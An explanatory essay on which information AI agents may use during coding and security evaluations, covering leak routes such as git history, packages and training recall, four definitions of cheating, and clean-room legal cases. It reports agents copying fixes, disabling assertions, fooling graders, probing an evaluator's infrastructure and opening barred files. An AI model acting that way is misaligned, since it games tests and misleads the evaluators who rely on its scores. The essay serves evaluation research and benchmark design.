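# Which information an AI agent may use: access rules and the clean-room model

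## How an answer can reach an agent

Access rules for AI agents set which information an agent may use during a task. They matter because an agent can often look up an answer that someone wanted it to work out. The answer may be in a leftover file or on a web page, or the model behind the agent may have memorised it in training. An evaluator who sees only a correct result cannot tell whether the agent derived it from permitted material or retrieved an existing answer. People who run agents on real computers also have to decide which information an agent may use, because the machine may hold passwords and private documents. Long before AI agents, engineers who wanted to build a compatible product without copying a rival's faced a similar problem. Their solution, the clean room, keeps the people who build the new product away from the original.

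If access rules are too loose, the agent can copy answers, which inflates its test scores, and secrets can leak when it runs on a working machine. Rules that are too strict severely limit the agent by cutting off documentation, packages and history that any engineer would consult.

### Agent, harness and workspace

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a harness, the ordinary software around the model, lets it act. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) describes how this loop works. The harness starts a history containing the task and sends it to the model with a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back. A reply without a tool call ends the run and counts as the final answer. The full record of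 messages, tool calls and results is called the transcript. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic explains to developers in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Text can therefore reach the model in only two ways. Either training stored it in the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, or the harness passed it in during the run.

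Whatever the agent's tools can reach during the task makes up its workspace: files, repository history, installed packages, logs, and the network if it is open. The operator, meaning whoever sets up and runs the agent, may have had a single project folder in mind. An agent with a command line can go well beyond that folder. The ability to run code is so flexible, according to CAISI's *Background* (2025), that it opens many unintended ways to solve a task. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models.)

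### From a real bug to a coding test

Much of the evidence on retrieval comes from coding tests, most of which follow a method that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. *SWE-bench* drew on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and a history of saved versions, or commits. Users report faults as issues. A developer proposes a repair as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it.

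Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after applying each repair and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the agent receives the text of an issue and the repository at its base state, the version from just before the real fix, and has to produce a change to the code. The evaluator then runs tests that are hidden from the agent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of them: tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, and regression tests that passed before and must still pass. The agent's change may look nothing like the original repair, as long as it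 passes both sets. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers checked by hand. Later benchmarks extend the format to other programming languages and longer jobs, as the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) records, and developers also train models on tasks of this kind, with a pass as the reward.

A weakness of this recipe is that every task it produces has an already published answer, because the tests must be validated against a merged fix.

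One of these tasks serves as an example throughout. Django, a Python library for building websites, had a faulty check that compared usernames with a pattern ending in a dollar sign. In a Python pattern, a dollar sign matches both the end of the text and the spot just before a final line break, so a username with an invisible line break at the end passed the check. Django's developers replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. Suppose an operator gives an agent the Django repository as it stood before the repair, with an issue that reports only the symptom. The corrected line is in the public repository and every later release, and from there it has spread to other machines and into training data.

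### The routes

That corrected line can reach the agent by seven routes: the prompt, files in the workspace, the repository's history, installed packages, the web, other agents, and the model's training memory. All except training memory pass through the harness, so an operator can close them in principle. In practice, it is hard to find them all, and closing them also removes other things the agent may need.

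The operator writes the prompt, but it can still contain the answer if it draws on a bug report, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix. The Django report apparently did, since the version that OpenAI extracted from Google's model Gemini 3 Flash contains the corrected pattern. An operator can remove the suggested fix and still have a fair task. Identifiers are easier to overlook. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes task texts that contained pull request numbers, which agents could use to find the fix in repository history that the evaluators had failed to remove.

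An agent may find the answer in a file on its machine. CAISI discovered that agents had found the secret string that solves one of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, a security benchmark, in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. An operator can delete any such file once he knows about it, and can keep the hidden tests off the machine until grading. Deleting files is not a solution on a computer that people use for work, where the operator has to restrict what the agent's account can open instead. Gui watched agents search whole disks for a newer copy of the source code, and notes that the same commands on a developer's workstation would reach the home directory, other repositories and credentials.

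Repository history leaks because Git, the program that keeps it, retains later commits when an evaluator resets a repository to its base state. Git saves each commit as an object and finds it through named pointers such as branches, and the reset only moves a pointer. If another branch or tag still leads to the repair, an ordinary `git log` or `git show` will display it. Otherwise, the commit stays in storage until Git clears it out, and an agent that knows the storage format can list it. Cleanup is often incomplete. The software that built the workspaces in *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed later commits only from Python projects. For projects in other languages, it cut the link to the online original but left the local history intact. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the same leak in the public workspaces of SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

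An operator can close this route completely by deleting the history and starting a new one whose only commit is the buggy version, as *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) does. The agent then also loses the older commits, which might have explained how the faulty line came about. Removing only what came after the buggy version keeps those commits, but the operator has to remove all of the later material.

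Installed packages can also contain the answer, though less obviously. A workspace for the Django task might include a later version of Django, either in a cache or as a second copy that another program needed. The agent can also download a later version itself. CAISI caught OpenAI's model o3 installing the newest release of the library it had to repair and reading the source there. Pinning package versions, emptying caches and banning new installations would prevent this, but would also hinder honest work, because some bugs concern the packages themselves. One of Gui's tasks was a build failure in the video software ffmpeg, and Gui concluded that agents that looked through the installed packages for that task were doing ordinary engineering.

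The web holds the public repository, every release, and often a discussion of the bug. In CAISI's Cybench runs, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a puzzle, searched it for text in the format of the secret string, and submitted what it found. An operator can cut off the network or allow only listed sites. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) allows no internet access for coding tests, and only package installation and an approved list of domains for security tests. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that issues sometimes link to images or other pages that an offline agent cannot open, but still bans web retrieval. Banning the web also helps little if the agent can still read the repository's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* treats web search and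 `git log` as two ways to reach the same answer.

An answer can pass from one agent to another when they share storage. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran agents in groups of four on short arithmetic tasks. Each agent had a scratch store for intermediate results, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. Two of the four tasks were halves of one calculation, and neither agent in the pair had the numbers for the other's half. When the agents shared a store, both agents in the pair submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store, this never happened in either version. A cache in which an earlier agent had saved its Django patch could pass on the answer in the same way. Separate storage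 closes this route, at least within the operator's own system, but it doesn't keep agents from finding transcripts that other people put online. *Glasseek* (2026) documents a case in which another agent's published transcript exposed both the answer to a search question and the path to it.

An agent can also recall an answer from its training data, and the operator cannot prevent this by changing the workspace. When OpenAI had Gemini 3 Flash prompted with only the identification number of the Django username task, the model returned the corrected pattern with the right file and line numbers. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) say that they could not block recall in the environment and had to rely on instructions to the agent. The operator can instead choose tasks the model is less likely to have seen. Jimenez and colleagues proposed in 2023 to keep adding issues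 more recent than a model's training data, which works until the next model trains on them too. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately.

Evaluators usually give this last route a separate name. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" only for a model's access to information that improperly reveals the solution to a test. CAISI distinguishes this from training data contamination, where the benchmark was already in the training set. The first can occur without the second, for example when an agent looks up a solution that appeared long after its model finished training.

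### Reach, reading, use and permission

Suppose the corrected Django line is somewhere in the workspace. This raises four separate questions: could the agent reach the line, did it read the line, did it use the line, and was it allowed to?

Whether an agent can reach an answer depends only on the workspace. Every agent in the leaky SWE-Bench-Pro workspaces could reach the repair, yet Claude Opus 4.6 displayed the commit containing it in fewer than 5% of tasks, and several other models' scores hardly changed once the later history was removed. A reachable answer is a reason to check the transcripts, but it is weak evidence that the agent used the answer in any particular run.

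When an agent reads a source outside the model, this leaves a trace in the transcript, but the agent may not have used what it read in its answer. In one run by Abrahamsson and colleagues, an agent opened a stored value of 77, which another agent had written over the first agent's value. It noted that 77 was wrong and submitted its own result of 52. CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 looked at commits from after the base state, but none in which it saw the actual fix for its issue. When a model recalls information, there is no tool call, so a reviewer has to rely on what the model writes in its reasoning.

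Whether an agent used an answer it had seen usually has to be inferred from the finished work, and sometimes the inference is easy. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reproduces a run on a different Django bug in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the repair in the history, remarked that the code base did not yet have it, and wrote an identical patch, including the explanatory comments. Agents can also use a source to different degrees. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol copied a published module for the automation tool Ansible into its workspace, and the checksums of the two files matched. On a task for the plotting library Matplotlib, the same model consulted the public code as a reference while it built controls to meet a newly generated requirement. An operator might well forbid the copying but welcome the consultation.

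The operator's rule determines what an agent may do, so the command alone doesn't show whether it was allowed. For example, `git log --all` lists the commits on every branch. Gui counts it as honest browsing, even if it brings up later commits, because engineers run it routinely. Ludwig and colleagues list it for their reviewers as an example of cheating. They also disagree about memory. Gui accepts recall because the knowledge was in the model before the run began, while Ludwig and colleagues count code written from remembered upstream source as an exploit. Suppose an agent listed all the commits in the Django repository, found nothing, and then wrote `\Z` because it remembered the real fix. It would have done nothing wrong under Gui's definition, but Ludwig and colleagues would fault it for both the listing and the recall.

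## What makes the use of a source illegitimate

Gui can judge the same command differently from Ludwig and colleagues because AI evaluators have no common definition of cheating. Evaluators use at least four tests to decide when an agent's use of a source is illegitimate. These tests mostly give the same result for an agent that copies a fix it was told not to look up, but they give different results for more ordinary conduct, such as searching the web for a bug when nobody has said not to.

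### Four tests

Under the rule test, an agent acts illegitimately when it goes outside the limits of its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes this approach in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). AISI counts an action as cheating if it is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" and serves to reach the goal by a shortcut or another solution that the task should not allow. AISI uses this definition for hacking exercises, in which a model has to find a secret string in a simulated environment. The model is assigned to break into computers, so only the scope separates the machine it should attack from the one it is running on. Calling an action cheating does not necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

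The measurement test is whether using the source makes the score invalid. Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure" and how the evaluator implemented it, so that the solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". CAISI judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, so a solution can count as cheating even if it breaks no written rule. CAISI does not try to establish whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome. People use test scores to predict how a model will perform elsewhere, and a score obtained through a loophole is a poor predictor however the model understood its instructions.

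The realistic-availability test compares the agent with a person doing the real job. It comes from CAISI's full definition of solution contamination, which covers cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not mean to provide and that nobody would have in the "realistic setting" the evaluation imitates. CAISI gives the example of later commits in a repository, since a programmer fixing a live bug cannot see how somebody else later fixed it.

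CAISI reasoned the same way when it rewrote the rules for CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack servers through known vulnerabilities. The old prompt limited agents to the information and files they were given. CAISI now lets them download a target's source code, because human researchers often do, but still forbids them to look up detailed analyses or exploit code. It presumably keeps this ban because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can develop the exploit itself. Realism alone can't explain the ban, since a human researcher could often read a published analysis too.

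Under Gui's content-and-time test, reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended work) starts when an agent obtains anything that dates from after the base state or that "encodes the answer itself". A reviewer can often apply this test by comparing dates, without knowing what the evaluator wanted to measure. But Gui's exceptions make the agent's aim matter too, at least for routine commands. For instance, Gui counts running `git log --all` as honest, partly because any later commits it displays are not its direct target.

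### Solution contamination and grader gaming

CAISI's measurement test covers two kinds of cheating, but only solution contamination is mainly about sources. In the other kind, grader gaming, the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

CAISI found grader gaming on two of its benchmarks. In one SWE-bench Verified task, an assertion (a check inside the program) failed when certain keys and values overlapped, and the fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead. In a CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to send a specially formatted request that would put a server into an infinite loop. The model instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was down.

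Grader gaming usually produces bad work, such as the o4-mini change that left the underlying bug in place. Solution contamination, however, can produce excellent work. An agent that copies `\Z` from the current release of Django has repaired the username check, and a user who only wanted working software has no reason to complain. But the copying misleads anyone who wanted to know whether the agent could have found the repair itself. Disputes about sources are therefore harder to settle than disputes about gamed graders, where one can usually point to a defect in the work.

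### Five cases

Five versions of the Django task show where the tests give different results. In the first, the agent's instructions do not mention the web, and it copies the corrected pattern from Django's public repository. In the second, the agent does the same thing even though its instructions tell it not to look up existing fixes.

In another version, there is no rule about the web, and the agent reads a public forum post older than the base state. The writer of the post got around the bug by stripping line breaks from usernames before Django checked them.

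In the other two versions, the operator wrote tests from the real fix. In one, the agent may run a test that compares patterns as text, and the error message prints the expected pattern, including `\Z`. In the other, the agent may not read the hidden tests but may submit drafts and learn whether they pass. It submits dozens of slightly different drafts, works out from the results which usernames the tests contain, and writes code to suit them.

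| Case | Rule test | Measurement test | Realistic-availability test | Content-and-time test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix copied from the web, no rule | Legitimate, unless outside the task's scope | Illegitimate | Illegitimate: no fix existed yet | Illegitimate |
| Fix copied from the web, against a rule | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| Older forum post with a workaround | Legitimate | Depends on whether research is part of the skill | Legitimate | Legitimate: older, and does not contain the repair |
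| Error message with the expected pattern | Legitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate: the test came from the later fix | Illegitimate as worded, but running tests is routine |
| Hidden tests inferred from permitted results | Legitimate, unless the rule also covers inference | Illegitimate | Illegitimate: the tests came from the later fix | Unclear: no single result contains the answer |

If a rule against looking up fixes is added, the verdict changes only under the rule test. The rule may well change what agents do, since Ludwig and colleagues found that an instruction to construct original solutions drastically reduced exploits. CAISI encountered a case close to the version without a rule, in which o3 looked up newer code on SWE-bench Verified using internet access that CAISI had given it for installing software. CAISI classed this as solution contamination even though it had allowed the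 access.

That lookup may also be illegitimate under the rule test, depending on how broadly one reads "out of scope". If the term covers every solution that the evaluator did not have in mind, the rule test becomes almost the same as the measurement test. The agent then loses the main benefit of a rule test, which is knowing the limits before it acts.

The measurement test is hard to apply to the forum post because the evaluator has to decide which skill is being measured. On its security tests, CAISI considers it legitimate to consult documentation and "cheat sheets" for a programming language, or to use FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, in cryptography puzzles, but it considers using walkthroughs of the puzzle cheating. A post with a workaround falls between these. Small changes to the post also matter. If an equally old post had suggested `\Z`, a working programmer could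 still have found it, so using it would pass the realistic-availability test but fail the content-and-time test, because the post would contain the answer.

Another weakness of the realistic-availability test is that somebody has to decide which real job the task represents. The table assumes that the agent stands in for a Django maintainer dealing with a new bug. But for a developer at a company that runs an old copy of Django, the fix already exists, and it is sensible to install it. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in *CheatBench* that retrieving a published solution can serve an ordinary request for software work. Their benchmark gives agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, from mathematics to protein design.

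*CheatBench* also has a rule for a case much like the inferred tests. In its creative writing task, an agent may pass another candidate's submission, unread, to the grader for comparison, in order to get a critique of its own piece. The agent cheats if it uses the feedback to expose the other candidate's text or puts that text into its answer. An operator who applied this rule to the Django task would let the agent test its drafts but not reconstruct the tests from the results.

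### Judging the agent and judging the score

Much of the disagreement in the table arises because the tests assess different things. The rule test assesses the agent's conduct, and the measurement test assesses whether the score means what the evaluator takes it to mean. The other two tests classify information, and an evaluator can use that classification to assess either the conduct or the score.

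An agent can behave badly without distorting the measurement, as an incident at AISI shows. AISI had misconfigured one of its hacking exercises so that nobody could solve it. The model under test wrote code and ran it on an external service on the open internet, trying to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI reports that no information leaked. The attempt therefore produced no false pass, but it was much worse conduct than copying a line of Django.

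CAISI also describes "unsuccessful cheating", such as guessing at a puzzle's secret string or editing tests that the grader restores before scoring. These attempts don't clearly fit its own definition of cheating, which requires the model to solve the task, so anyone who objects to them has to object to the conduct itself.

*CheatBench* is at the opposite extreme, because the scores on several of its tasks don't measure how well an agent can do them. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, but the checker accepts only positions near coordinates unrelated to the real location. In another, the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, but the checker rejects the correct count. Phan and colleagues designed these tasks to find out what an agent does when honest work keeps failing.

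### Can an agent break a rule it was never given?

Phan and colleagues think that using a source can be illegitimate even when no explicit rule forbids it. People judge fraud and plagiarism by expectations that usually go unstated, and an interviewer expects a candidate to work independently without listing every forbidden act. They also leave the rule unwritten for a practical reason: an explicit ban would turn the task into a test of following instructions and suggest to the agent that someone was checking for that offence.

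Most of their prompts therefore convey the expectation through the setting, although a few state a restriction explicitly, such as a ban on computing with code. An agent that receives an ordinary request for a proof may consult a file that already contains one, but consulting the same file can be cheating if the request is part of an interview. Merely coming across a clue to the file's location is never cheating.

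At least one agent evidently recognised such an expectation. Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for a manager who would assess its abilities. After the checker had rejected seven designs, the model judged, according to its reasoning summary, that submitting a colleague's work as its own would misrepresent what it could do, and that it should not look at that work. Its next command opened the colleague's file. Because the model had already recognised the expectation, the lack of a written rule would be a poor excuse.

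A broader experiment by Phan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Adding "Don't cheat!" to their prompts reduced the average cheating score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 47.4% to 2.8% and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 46.0% to 13.1%. The reminder does not mention any file or action, so an agent that stops opening the wrong files after reading it must already have had some way of telling which files were wrong.

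The reminder may have worked by hinting at surveillance, but Phan and colleagues found no sign that suspicion restrains agents in general. The cheating rate was 74.6% in runs where the agent voiced a suspicion that someone was testing its honesty, and 62.3% in the others. This comparison is weak evidence because an agent that has found the bait has both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat. Reminders also did not work on every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 58.9% after "Don't cheat!", and a request to submit its own work raised its score from 74.9% to 79.6%.

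Some agents may also misunderstand what the evaluator wants. When AISI asked models about actions it had classed as cheating, the models often said these were allowed, and AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect real misunderstanding. Evaluators have also sometimes written poor instructions, from which an agent could hardly work out the intended rule. CAISI discovered that it had never told agents not to look up walkthroughs for Cybench, and its CVE-Bench prompt ruled out research that CAISI considered reasonable.

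One sentence in a prompt can greatly change how often agents cheat. In a chess test by the researcher Dean Valentine, agents had access to a chess engine, but using it counted as cheating. The prompt asked them to show that they could "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues replaced that sentence with one about playing chess "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with twenty games in each condition. Much of the original cheating seems to have been a response to an impossible request.

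It is reasonable to blame an agent for using a source only if the agent had notice that the source was off limits. An operator can give that notice through a written rule or through a context that leaves no real doubt. A bare request to repair Django gives no such notice, so an agent that fetches the published fix has done nothing wrong. If the operator says that the exercise will assess the agent's own debugging, fetching the fix is much harder to defend.

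Some evaluators also ask whether a breach was deliberate. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do AI research, has an audit procedure that separates honest errors of method from deliberate manipulation, partly by checking whether the agent admitted its failures or covered them up. Any change to the grading script counts as a critical violation, whether or not it was deliberate. AISI found that models often carried out the offending action without writing any reasoning about it, so the transcript may not show intent.

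### Invalid scores without wrongdoing

A score can also be invalid when the agent has behaved properly. Suppose the agent runs the Django test as instructed and reads the expected pattern in the error message. It has broken no rule and cannot reasonably be expected to forget what it read, but passing the test does not show that it could have diagnosed the bug. The secret string in the Cybench configuration file raises the same problem, because an agent could find it while searching its files in good faith. So does a fix that the model remembers from training, which Gui accepts as honest work.

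These accidents also distort comparisons. If two equally capable models work in a repository that contains later commits, and only one model reads them, that model will rank higher. CAISI points out that the loophole in effect penalises the model that kept closer to the intent of its instructions.

Operators who set different access rules can produce the same distortion, even if no agent uses a source that its own rules forbid. CAISI was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when it learned that other evaluators were running it without. It learned this from their published transcripts because the benchmark's documentation did not specify a clear preferred configuration.

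One might object that the measurement test gives evaluators too much power. Their intent may not be written down, and an evaluator who dislikes a result could decide afterwards that the agent had found it in the wrong way. CAISI partly addresses this by advising that prompts state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". But its definition of cheating still extends beyond those rules, so an agent could follow all of them and still produce a result that CAISI considers invalid.

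This is less unfair than it sounds, provided that the evaluator judges the score separately from the agent's conduct. Discarding a score corrects a measurement, which can be wrong even if the agent had no notice. Calling the agent a cheat accuses it of misconduct, and that does require notice. Evaluators use the word "cheating" in both cases, which blurs the difference.

### Recording attempts, access and use separately

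An evaluator needs a record that supports both judgements. Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Better Score*, propose one as part of a rubric for reviewing agents that build machine-learning models for physics. The main task is to recover a clean signal from the noisy readings of a dark-matter detector. One criterion is whether the agent was entitled to the information it used, given its role, the stage of the work and the part of the data involved. For example, an agent may use the true signals in the training data to fit a model, but the finished model has to work from the noisy input.

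When Ma and colleagues suspect a breach of this information entitlement, they record the permission that applied, what the agent requested, what the tool returned, what content became accessible and how the agent then used it. They distinguish between a denied attempt, successful access and actual use, and they attribute the event to the agent, the harness or the evaluator. In their example, an agent asks for a protected file, receives a permission error and continues with permitted data. They would record this as an attempt under the task's policy, but not as a leak. They also state that permitted feedback is not leakage, so the agent's reading of the Django error message would not count as leakage.

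A denied attempt to reach a source gives the agent no answer, though it may be evidence about the agent's conduct. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports 425 requests to public code-hosting sites in 26 of 86 audited tasks. The network controls refused all of them, so they could not have supplied any proofs. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which tests agents on recreating existing software, counts suspicious operations whether they succeed, fail or are blocked, and notes that the count does not establish successful access or malicious intent.

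An agent that accesses barred information without using it may still earn a valid test score, but the access itself can be a breach. For example, opening a confidential salary file exposes it even if the agent then ignores the contents. *DeputyBench* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated company respect the limits of their authority. It scores reads of protected information as well as final actions, because gathering evidence can itself violate policy. Using barred information undermines a test score even when the harness supplied it by mistake, but the record should then name the harness as the cause.

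*CheatBench* combines these events in its mathematics category, which has two settings. Phan and colleagues count a failed attempt to open the planted proof as cheating in one setting but require a successful inspection in the other. Both settings contribute to the same percentage, so readers cannot tell from that figure alone how often an agent saw a proof. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, avoids this problem by recording the request, the policy decision and the completed payment separately. It does not try to infer from these records whether the agent's intentions were good.

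There is still little evidence of how well the entitlement criterion works in a real dispute. Ma and colleagues wrote it for one physics task and refined the rubric on the same archives they later judged. Across 856 completed experiments, they confirmed no case of unauthorised information use under the rubric entry that distinguishes attempted use from actual use.

The reviewers did find 27 models, all from the coding agent Claude Code, that broke a related rule. The task required each model to treat each segment of data independently, but these models stored information from earlier segments and used it in later predictions. Every segment was permitted data, so a log of file access would not have revealed the violation. The reviewers had to trace the stored values through the code to see how the models used them.

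## Clean-room design: separating those who have seen from those who build

Reviewers may have to trace a source through the finished work to find out how a builder used it, as they did with the dark-matter models. A clean room avoids most of this tracing because the builder never sees the source. Companies use one when they have studied a competitor's product, or hold the competitor's confidential information, and want to build something similar that they can defend in court.

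### The procedure

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide by US trade secret specialists, recommends that a company begin with a written protocol that describes the barred information well enough for people to recognise it, without disclosing it. The protocol also lists each person's role and the dates they joined or left. The company may ask candidates for the building team about their earlier jobs. Experience with industry-standard technology is welcome, but the company can have reason to exclude someone who has worked with the competitor's own technology.

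If the builders need to know how an existing product behaves, a "dirty team" studies the product. Team members may examine everything about it that the company can lawfully show them. They then write a functional specification, which describes what the new product must do and leaves out the barred material.

A reviewer, usually called the monitor, checks the specification before anyone on the building side reads it. In the procedure in IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023), if the specification contains barred material, the monitor marks the problems and returns it to the dirty team rather than rewriting it. The dirty team revises and resubmits it until the monitor has no more objections.

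The specification goes to the "clean team" only after this. The team's members have never seen the original, and they build the product from the specification. When something is unclear, they send a question to the monitor, who passes it to the dirty team and checks the reply for barred material. The monitor may also inspect the finished product. Some companies only copy the monitor on messages to the clean team. The Sedona Conference also accepts this, but the monitor then cannot stop a leak before the clean team reads it.

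The company keeps a log of all this. According to IPWatchdog's *Clean Room Development to Prevent the Spread of ‘Infectious IP’* (2023), the protocol should ensure that violations, "while not impossible, would almost certainly be noticed and recorded". The company may have to show the log to an opponent. Some US courts have let an opponent see even a lawyer's messages to the clean team, if the opponent needed them to judge whether the barrier had worked.

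The barrier controls what the builders see, so nobody has to judge whether a programmer resisted using something he had read. Because the specification is the only permitted channel, an outsider can check one set of documents instead of reconstructing what the builders knew. The log is then needed to prove that there was no other channel.

The best-known early clean rooms produced copies of the IBM personal computer. IBM had assembled its 1981 machine largely from parts anyone could buy, but it held the copyright in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer and connects programs to the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had printed the BIOS code in a technical manual, so many engineers who understood the machine had already read it. Compaq had some engineers study the code and describe what it did. Other engineers, who had not read the code, then wrote a compatible version for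 the portable computer Compaq announced in 1982. Phoenix Technologies did the same two years later and sold its BIOS to other manufacturers.

### Clean rooms in court

In *NEC v. Intel*, NEC used a clean room as an experiment. Intel had accused NEC of copying the microcode of Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors. Microcode consists of the tiny instructions inside a chip that carry out each of its operations. NEC had studied Intel's microcode, so it could not claim to be unaware of it. Instead, it had an engineer write new microcode with the appropriate hardware but no access to either company's version. Tech Monitor reported at the end of the hearings that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

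Judge William Gray found the clean-room version to be strong evidence for NEC. If someone who had never seen Intel's microcode wrote much the same thing, hardware constraints probably explained the similarities. In February 1989 he ruled that microcode could be copyrighted but that NEC had not infringed, and that Intel had in any case forfeited its copyright (*Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*, Los Angeles Times).

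An evaluator could run this experiment with agents. Suppose one agent had access to the published Django fix and wrote `\Z`. If other agents in sealed workspaces usually write `\Z` too, the matching line is weak evidence that the first agent copied it.

Altai, a Texas software company, used a clean room to repair a product that already contained copied code. According to Judge Walker (1992) in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, the programmer Claude Arney left Computer Associates for Altai in 1984. He knowingly violated his employment agreements by taking the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let a scheduling program run on different IBM operating systems. Without anyone else at Altai knowing, he used it to write a similar component called OSCAR, copying about 30% of OSCAR's code from ADAPTER.

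Computer Associates found out in 1988 and sued. James Williams, who had recruited Arney, asked him which sections he had taken, but did not look at the ADAPTER code himself. Altai locked away Arney's copy, excluded him from the project and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on the first version. Williams gave them a description of the operating system services that the program had to handle, and they finished the rewrite in about six months. Altai had to pay $364,444 for the copied version, but the courts found that the rewritten one did not infringe the copyright. (The appeals court later sent a separate trade secret claim back to the trial court.)

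The courts assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER even during the rewrite and compared the two programs, rather than treating the rewriting procedure as a defence in itself. The procedure helped because it produced a program without the copied code. It was looser than the one the Sedona Conference describes, since Williams both questioned the tainted programmer and briefed the new ones.

The game developer Accolade separated its work into two stages but had no formal clean room. It wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Judge Reinhardt explained in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992) that Accolade's engineers bought three Sega games, turned their machine code back into readable code, and looked for what the games had in common. They tested their conclusions by modifying the programs and wrote up the results in a development manual. Accolade said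 it then created its own games using only the manual.

The trial judge suggested that Accolade could have avoided the lawsuit by using a clean room. The appeals court called this a clear error. Clean-room programmers work from a functional specification, and nobody could write one for the Genesis without first taking Sega's code apart. A clean room would only have limited which employees saw that code. The court held that taking a program apart is fair use if it is the only way to reach the unprotected functional elements and there is a legitimate reason for doing so. It left open whether the finished games infringed Sega's copyright.

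In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same appeals court ruled that Connectix had made fair use of Sony's BIOS while developing a commercial program for playing PlayStation games on a personal computer. Connectix's engineers copied and ran the BIOS repeatedly throughout development and disassembled parts of it, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court refused to make the outcome depend on whether the engineers could have managed with fewer copies. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright does not protect a program's functionality or its programming language, and that a licensee may study how the program behaves to learn the ideas behind it.

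A company can therefore win without a clean room, or lose because the one it set up was unconvincing. The Sedona Conference states that trade secret law does not generally require clean rooms. It cites a company that hired outside firms to design new chip layouts but still failed to satisfy the court because of evidence of contamination. Another court remarked that a clean room is valuable only if its procedures make certain that "no improper material passes through the walls".

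### When the specification contains the answer

A barrier between two teams is useless if the specification passed between them contains the barred material. Something like this happened at Accolade. According to the employees who wrote it, the company's first manual contained none of Sega's code. When Accolade learned that its game would not run on a new version of the console, its engineers went back to Sega's programs and identified a short piece of code that the console searched for at start-up. They added that code to the manual as a standard file for every game.

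The file was only about 20 to 25 bytes long, in games of at least 500,000 bytes, but it was Sega's code. It got into the games through the document that was supposed to contain only descriptions. Accolade had a good excuse, because the console checked for that exact code and nobody in the industry was known to have another way past the check. The court ruled that the code was functional and that trademark law could not bar Accolade from using it.

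An evaluator has a harder problem, because a specification can reveal the answer without containing any of the original code. Suppose a reading agent studies the real Django fix and writes a specification for a building agent. If it writes that the check must reject usernames ending in a line break, it only restates the symptom, and the building agent still has to find the cause. But writing that the pattern must match only at the very end of the text identifies the fault, and leaves the building agent little to do except look up the right symbol.

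In a copyright clean room, the second sentence would be an acceptable functional description. Copyright protects how a program is written but not its ideas, so these clean rooms are designed to let ideas through. Even Altai's rewrite kept an idea Arney had brought from ADAPTER, that of a separate component for communicating with the operating system. In a debugging test, however, the idea is the answer, so an evaluator who uses the clean-room model has to decide which ideas the building agent should work out for itself, and cannot rely on a filter that looks only for copied code.

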